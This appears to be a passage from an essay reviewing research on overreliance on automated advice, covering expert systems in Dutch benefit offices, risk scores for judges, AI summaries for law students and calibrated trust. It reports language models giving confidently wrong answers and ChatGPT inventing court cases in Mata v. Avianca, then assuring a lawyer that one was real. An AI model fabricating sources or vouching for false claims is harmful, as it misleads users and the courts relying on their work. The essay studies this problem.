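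The experiments have limits. People took the final test within minutes, and the task was trivial compared with a legal case. Green arrows pointed to the fact in the version without a recommendation and to the answer in the others, so the layout may have caused part of the effect. People with a high need for cognition learned more from the fact alone than others did (0.39 against 0.26), which suggests that the remedy most helps the people who need it least. The AI never made a mistake, so the experiments couldn't test whether people who have to draw their own conclusions also catch more errors.

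The failure of the second version, in which people answered first, is harder to reconcile with Dijkstra's account. Answering first was one of the interventions that reduced overreliance in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. People who answer first apparently follow wrong advice less often but learn no more from the adviser. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that a first answer makes people reflect on what they already know, and that they then accept or reject the recommendation without combining it with their own knowledge. If so, a user could reject the refund advice because she had already remembered her friend's made-to-measure blind, and later recall none of the program's rules.

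### Wrong answers from language models

In the 2026 experiments, people received fluent answers on almost any subject and often could not check them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports an extreme case. Marcoccia and colleagues asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that rarely appear in written text, so the language model's answers were almost always wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

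One of the five experiments measured confidence among 812 people. Without AI advice, participants were right on 28% of questions and rated their confidence at about 30 on average. With the advice, they were right on 10% and rated their confidence at about 76. Some participants won ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. In this group, confidence still rose from 38 to 74 with the advice, and accuracy fell from 33% to 17%.

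With those payments, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. If the confidence ratings can be read as percentages, the participants with AI advice behaved sensibly given what they believed about their chances, but they lost about six cents a question because that belief was badly wrong. Users may therefore weigh costs and benefits and still choose badly, because a confident answer from a machine can make them overestimate their chance of being right.

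In a later experiment with 853 people, the advice appeared automatically, so getting it took no effort. Without payments, the share of questions that participants declined fell from 35% to 1%, and those with advice answered only 7% correctly. They can hardly be blamed for not studying the advice, because a one-line answer about a uniform contains nothing to study. They could instead have considered whether they remembered the film and, if so, what they remembered.

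Marcoccia and colleagues also describe work by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied an AI system's accuracy. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect. Dijkstra similarly reported that people who followed incorrect advice found the cases easier. Marcoccia and colleagues assigned people to the advice at random, so in their experiments the advice must have caused the rise in confidence.

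The evidence on effort and memory with language models is less direct. Marcoccia and colleagues cite Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) for neural evidence that help from a language model changes people's mental activity during a task. They also cite Lee and colleagues (2025), among others, on deskilling, the loss of ability that may follow from handing work to a machine. Neither a change in brain activity nor a loss of skill is the same as forgetting a particular piece of advice. The film experiments and those by Jones and colleagues used wrong answers but mainly measured what people chose and how sure they were. Researchers could easily add to either design a test of what people remember after accepting a wrong answer from a language model.

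It is also unclear whether people check less as they get used to these systems. In the three-wave survey *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the share of users who believed all of an AI system's results on simple problems were correct rose from 22% to 48%. But only 19 people answered in the first wave and 23 in the third, and the share who thought only some were correct also rose slightly.

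### Which predictions survived

The experiments best support Dijkstra's prediction about memory, that the same people, with the same knowledge, take in less of the reasoning when an adviser supplies the answer. They partly support his prediction about errors. Making people think first reduced overreliance, but people given no advice still caught far more of the same errors. The experiments give little support to his idea that studying the advice is what protects people. Users who answered first seem to have relied on their own knowledge, and users given feedback relied on the adviser's record.

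If people accept advice because it is reasonable to save effort, forcing them to think should have a drawback. It did in the meal experiment, where people rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, so overall accuracy did not improve. But saving effort does not easily explain why some people worked out the right verdict on a defendant and then backed away from it, since they had already done the work. It could explain this only if they thought the system was more likely to be right than they were, and they had little reason to think so when seven witnesses contradicted the system.

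In both the meal experiment and the criminal cases, people did better when they consulted their own knowledge before the advice arrived, as expected if prior knowledge matters. The nutrition experiments contradict the strongest version of this view, that poor recall merely reflects what people knew beforehand. Prior knowledge could still explain much of the gap that Dijkstra found, because he compared different people and gave them wrong advice. Gajos and Mamykina tested memory with an adviser that was always right, while Buçinca and colleagues tested wrong advice but not memory. An experiment that tested memory with wrong advice, and randomly assigned people to receive either a conclusion or only the rules, would come closest to showing why Dijkstra's 36 participants remembered so little.

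## Incorrect advice in legal work and what it means for trust

In most of these experiments, nobody's income or liberty depended on the answer. Officials, judges and lawyers make decisions with serious consequences for other people, which gives them a reason to check a program's advice, as a larger bonus did for people solving mazes. But many of them use the same program for years, and if it is usually right, they have a reason to stop checking.

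### Expert systems in Dutch benefit offices

Dutch benefit offices come closest to Dijkstra's setting, because their officials have used rule-based expert systems on real claims. In the 1980s, developers built Tessec, an expert system for decisions under the General Assistance Act, the Dutch law on basic income support. Svensson (2002) recounts that several studies found it could improve these decisions, but municipalities did not adopt it and its development stopped. Twenty years later, municipalities were widely using the MR-systems, very similar systems that did the same work. Svensson attributes the difference to changed attitudes towards the role of legislation. If he is right, an office's decision to adopt a program is weak evidence of the program's quality.

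Studies showing that a program can improve decisions do not establish how officials use it from day to day. Svensson (2002), in *The Use of Legal Expert Systems in Administrative Decision Making*, remarks that some people were quick to cite the results as evidence that expert systems were valuable tools for the welfare state. Groothuis and Svensson (2000), in *Expert system support and juridical quality*, asked whether such systems guaranteed that clients received correct treatment.

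A program can contribute to a wrong decision even if its rules and reasoning are correct. The refund program could contain every exception in the statute and still give the wrong answer if its user typed in the wrong delivery date. In *The use of legal knowledge-based systems in public administration*, de Bruin, Prakken and Svensson (2002) drew five possible causes of such errors from the literature, all in the interaction between a program and its user. They then used the list to look for risks in a system that helped a Dutch municipality process claims for income support.

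*Applying ICTs in Juridical Decision-making bij Government Agencies in The Netherlands* (Groothuis, 2006) shows what can go wrong in one municipality's use of MR-ABW, a program that about a fifth of Dutch municipalities had. An official answers the program's questions and sees an intermediate conclusion after each answer. The program then drafts an advisory report and the text of the decision. The official can change these drafts or print them as they are.

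Groothuis randomly selected 30 of the 1,145 first applications the municipality decided in 1999 and checked each file against the requirements of the Act and general administrative law. She found 25 errors and sorted them by how much help the program gave with the task.

| Help from the program | Errors of content | Errors of wording | Errors of procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Incomplete | 5 | 11 | 0 |
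| None | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The single error in a task with full help probably arose because the official answered one of the program's questions incorrectly. Incomplete help accounted for 16 errors. In 11 of these, the program had drafted grounds for the decision that fell short of the legal standard, and officials left them in. Officials also made errors over sanctions on claimants. The program drafted text for imposing a sanction but did not help officials consider the circumstances that the Act required them to take into account, and they skipped that step.

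The sanction cases resemble the curtain case because the officials overlooked what the program left out. Researchers on automation bias would call this an error of omission. Groothuis warns that users may rely too much on an expert system and not use their own knowledge, and she recommends training to make them aware of this risk.

But her files can't show that reliance on the program caused the errors. Officials also made eight errors in tasks where the program gave no help. Groothuis doesn't report how many tasks of each kind the 30 decisions involved, so we can't tell from her counts which kind officials were more likely to get wrong. She also had no comparable decisions made without the program, and officials who had always neglected those circumstances would have left the same gaps in the files.

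### Why judges may ignore advice that officials accept

Criminal courts in the United States seem to show the opposite pattern. Many give judges a risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offence. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on these scores and concluded that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

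The review gives particular weight to the first randomised field trial, which had a sample of 1,891. Judges who received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score, followed them 70% of the time. But their rates of error about reoffending, in either direction, did not differ significantly from the control group's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign in this literature that judges rely too much on the scores. They also cite Stevenson and Doleac's finding that the influence of a sentencing score in Virginia declined over time.

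The trial is weaker evidence against overreliance than it seems. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, following the recommendations helps judges avoid 30 mistakes but leads them to make 30 others. The error rate would stay the same even though judges followed bad advice 30 times. This is plausible because diagnostic programs led clinicians to add some correct diagnoses and drop others. To detect overreliance, a researcher needs cases in which the advice was wrong and the judge would have been right without it. Such cases are hard to identify in bail decisions because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The 70% is equally ambiguous because judges would often have made the same decision without the advice.

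Scores also seem to matter more in some places than in others. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) describes a second randomised trial, in Polk County, Iowa, where the same assessment shifted some decisions towards more lenient conditions and others towards harsher ones, without a corresponding change in reoffending. Another study found that judges in Travis County, Texas, detained fewer people before trial after the county introduced a score.

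Still, judges often override recommendations, according to the research Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, and they have reasons to do so that a benefit official may lack. One is that a score covers only part of the decision. It uses a few recorded facts, such as age and criminal history, while the judge also sees the defendant and the details of the case. In sentencing, she normally has to consider punishment and deterrence as well. She can therefore believe the score is perfectly accurate and still reject the recommendation.

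The form of the advice probably matters too. A judge receives the score as one item among many and has to make her own decision. MR-ABW guides the official through the whole case and drafts the letter, so he can print it if he agrees but has to rewrite it if he disagrees. Nobody seems to have tested whether the form of the advice explains the difference between judges and officials, but this explanation fits the evidence that automation bias is stronger when a system recommends a specific action.

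Checking a benefit calculation may also be harder than forming an opinion about a defendant. In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) cite Lyell and Coiera's finding that automation bias can arise even when people have only one task, particularly if the system's work is complicated to verify. They add that people under a heavy mental load may over-rely on a system even if they trust it little. An official with many claims to process and a complicated statute to apply might therefore accept a computer's draft without much trust in it.

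A judge who ignores a computer's score may be relying on another adviser without checking the advice, rather than studying the case closely. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a 1975 study found that judges claimed to consider many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. That would fit the suggestion from the financial-advice experiment that people defer most to human professionals.

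Judges vary in how well they override an algorithm's scores. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that a minority did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely than the others to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address predicted little about misconduct. In Virginia, black defendants received longer sentences when judges departed from the recommendation. A judge may reject advice because of an irrelevant detail or a prejudice, so rejection in court is not always the careful choice that research on wrong advice can make it seem.

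### Law students and invented cases

Researchers seldom see how private lawyers use advice, because lawyers keep their work confidential. Nielsen and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 206 students from nine American law schools. Each student read three complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and answered detailed questions about them, such as the state where a company had an address for service. The students also judged whether the plaintiff should win. The researchers randomly gave them a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting of the text, both, or no help.

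Students with only the highlighting took an average of 941 seconds, about 30% less than the 1,338 seconds for those without help. Average accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups. The highlighting didn't change how students assessed the plaintiff's case or make them less likely to scroll to the end of the document. The summary alone saved no time, perhaps because one sentence couldn't answer such detailed questions.

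This is good evidence that legal readers can save time without losing accuracy when the AI's output is good. It isn't evidence about incorrect advice, because Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints whose AI summaries two attorneys had both judged ready to publish. Of the 100 complaints they started with, 58 met that standard, and for nine, neither attorney judged the summary ready. If the highlighting had missed the one passage a case depended on, a hurried reader might have missed it too.

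The form of help may matter as much as its quality. Highlighting gives no conclusion, so the student still has to read the passage and decide what follows from it. The nutrition experiments suggest that people learn more this way than when an adviser also provides the answer. But Nielsen and colleagues did not test memory after the complaints had disappeared from the screen, so their experiment can't confirm this for legal texts.

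Courts have seen a more obvious kind of incorrect advice from language models. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that the case was. He had also searched for one of the cases himself and, when he couldn't find it, assumed it was unpublished or hard to obtain.

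Counts of filings with invented citations show that some lawyers do not properly verify what a language model gives them, since a lawyer who tried to read an invented case would not find it. The counts can't show what share of lawyers make this mistake, because they omit lawyers who delete an invented case before filing and those whose opponent and judge both miss it. The count may rise because lawyers have become less careful, because more of them use language models, or because judges have started looking for invented cases.

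It is also unusually easy to prove that a cited case was invented. When a lawyer cites a real case that doesn't support the argument, the error is harder to detect because someone has to read the case, and a count of invented citations leaves it out. Such errors are closer to the curtain case, where every rule exists but the conclusion is wrong.

### Matching trust to what a system can do

Lee and See argue that trust should match what a system can actually do, which they call calibration. A person overtrusts a system if her trust exceeds its capabilities and distrusts it if her trust falls short of them. Lawyers and officials should not simply trust computers less. A benefit official who recalculated every claim by hand would take longer and might introduce new mistakes.

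When errors cluster, trust that is calibrated on average can still be wrong for particular kinds of cases. The refund program failed only on made-to-measure goods, so a user who judges it by its overall accuracy will trust it slightly too little on standard orders and far too much on made-to-measure ones, such as curtains.

Lee and See have two further terms for what she lacks. Resolution is how precisely her trust varies with the system's capability. Functional specificity is how far she trusts particular functions of the system rather than the system as a whole. The officials who used MR-ABW needed a good deal of both, because they could rely on the program where it gave full help but should have been suspicious of its drafts on sanctions.

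This kind of trust is hard to acquire. In Lee and See's account, people rely on trust when a system is too complex to understand fully. But a user who doesn't understand the refund program has no obvious way to discover that it handles made-to-measure goods badly. Someone has to tell her, or she has to see it fail on such an order and find out why.

Managers have a similar problem, because they can learn very little about whether their staff's trust is appropriate from how often staff agree with the program. Suppose a program is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. One official accepts every conclusion, so his agreement rate is 100%. A second studies every file and rejects exactly the 50 wrong conclusions. A third rejects 50 conclusions at random and on average catches two or three of the errors. The second and third both have an agreement rate of 95%, so their manager can't tell from this figure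 which of them is careful.

Finding a case easy can mislead users about the quality of their decision. Dijkstra's participants who always accepted incorrect advice found the cases easier than the others did. Satisfaction with a decision can also mislead. In the hiring experiment, people who had read a warning rated their decisions more highly but did not choose significantly better applicants.

Nielsen and colleagues describe a study by Norkute and colleagues in which two legally trained employees reviewed AI summaries of complaints. When the program also highlighted the words that had most influenced each summary, the reviewers needed 83 seconds per document instead of 148. They also expressed more trust in the summaries, although the highlighting had not made the summaries more accurate. It may have given the reviewers a good reason for trust by helping them check faster, but the study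 could not show this because it had no numerical measure of the quality of their work. With only two participants, the study is at most an illustration of how trust can change even when the advice stays the same.

Better evidence would come from cases in which someone independent knows the right answer. A municipality could compare a random sample of decisions with the law, as Groothuis did. It could also adapt Dijkstra's method by giving officials closed files with a mix of correct and incorrect advice. Officials who trust the program to the right degree would reject much of the incorrect advice and little of the correct advice. Both checks would take time and money.

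### What a signature guarantees

Organisations often rely on a person's sign-off as protection against a program's mistakes. Around 80 municipalities use a rule-based system to help their staff decide on benefit applications, according to the *Social Domain* entry (last changed in August 2025) in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. One description in the register states that the employee is responsible for the final decision and that the municipality foresees no major risks in using the system's decision trees. But another entry lists misread rules and incomplete input as possible risks, and training, spot checks and audits among the remedies.

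A signature protects a claimant only to the extent that the person who signs has studied the decision. Suppose an official signs 1,000 decisions a year, of which 50 are wrong. He closely studies one file in ten and catches 60% of the errors in those files. On average he will catch three errors, and the other 47 wrong decisions will go out with his signature, looking the same to claimants as the rest.

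A lawyer's signature on a filing may make errors more likely to be missed if a later reader takes it as proof that someone has checked. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer who signed the filing had not read the invented cases it cited because he had relied on the colleague who did the research.

Groothuis's other case study gives a reason not to assume that human involvement makes decisions correct. The Dutch planning ministry used an expert system called IHS for housing assistance. It processed 75% of applications without human involvement, and nobody read its decisions before they went out. Groothuis examined a random 200 of the 1,031,000 first decisions from one year and found 21 errors, none of which concerned the decision's content. Most were incomplete explanations caused by the program's standard text.

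Finding no errors of content in 200 decisions is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, which would mean some 15,000 wrong decisions that year. The result is still far better than the municipality's eight errors of content in 30 decisions. The comparison is unfair to the municipal officials, because the housing rules left no room for judgement, while the Act they applied required them to consider a claimant's circumstances. But it suggests that the nature of the rules, and how completely a program covers them, can matter more than whether an official is involved.

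Legal rules can also encourage human involvement that is only a formality. Groothuis describes a provision of Dutch privacy law, based on a European directive, that gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automatic processing. The right did not apply if the agency safeguarded their interests, for example by letting them give their views. An agency might respond to the provision by asking an official to approve each decision. If the official approves the decisions without reading them, they receive no additional scrutiny.

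Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation bias and to override the output. The power to override is useful only if they notice that the output is wrong. Awareness alone is unlikely to achieve much, judging by the hiring experiment, where a written warning led to some extra checking but no clear improvement in decisions.

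Judicial review allows a person in England and Wales to ask a court whether a public body acted lawfully. Kazim and Tomlinson argue that several existing grounds for review could cover automation bias, although courts had not yet applied the principles of judicial review to it at the time of writing. An official who looks only at a program's output may have failed to take account of relevant considerations, though they note that this ground has a limited scope. If he follows the output without reflection, he may have fettered his discretion, which means giving up a judgement the law requires him to make. He may also have breached his duty of inquiry if he relied on the program instead of finding out the facts he needed.

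These grounds could apply even if the program's output is correct. Kazim and Tomlinson give the example of a system that gives an official one accurate piece of information, after which the official overlooks everything else that matters. The Dutch sanction cases followed much the same pattern. An English court hearing such a case could ask whether the official had considered the claimant's circumstances, and could point to a gap in the file.

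Proof would be much harder if the program drafted a complete set of reasons and the official signed it unread, because the file would look as if he had considered everything. A log showing that he never opened the statute might help the claimant. Otherwise she would probably do better to show that the decision itself was wrong, by finding the missing exception that the official was supposed to catch.
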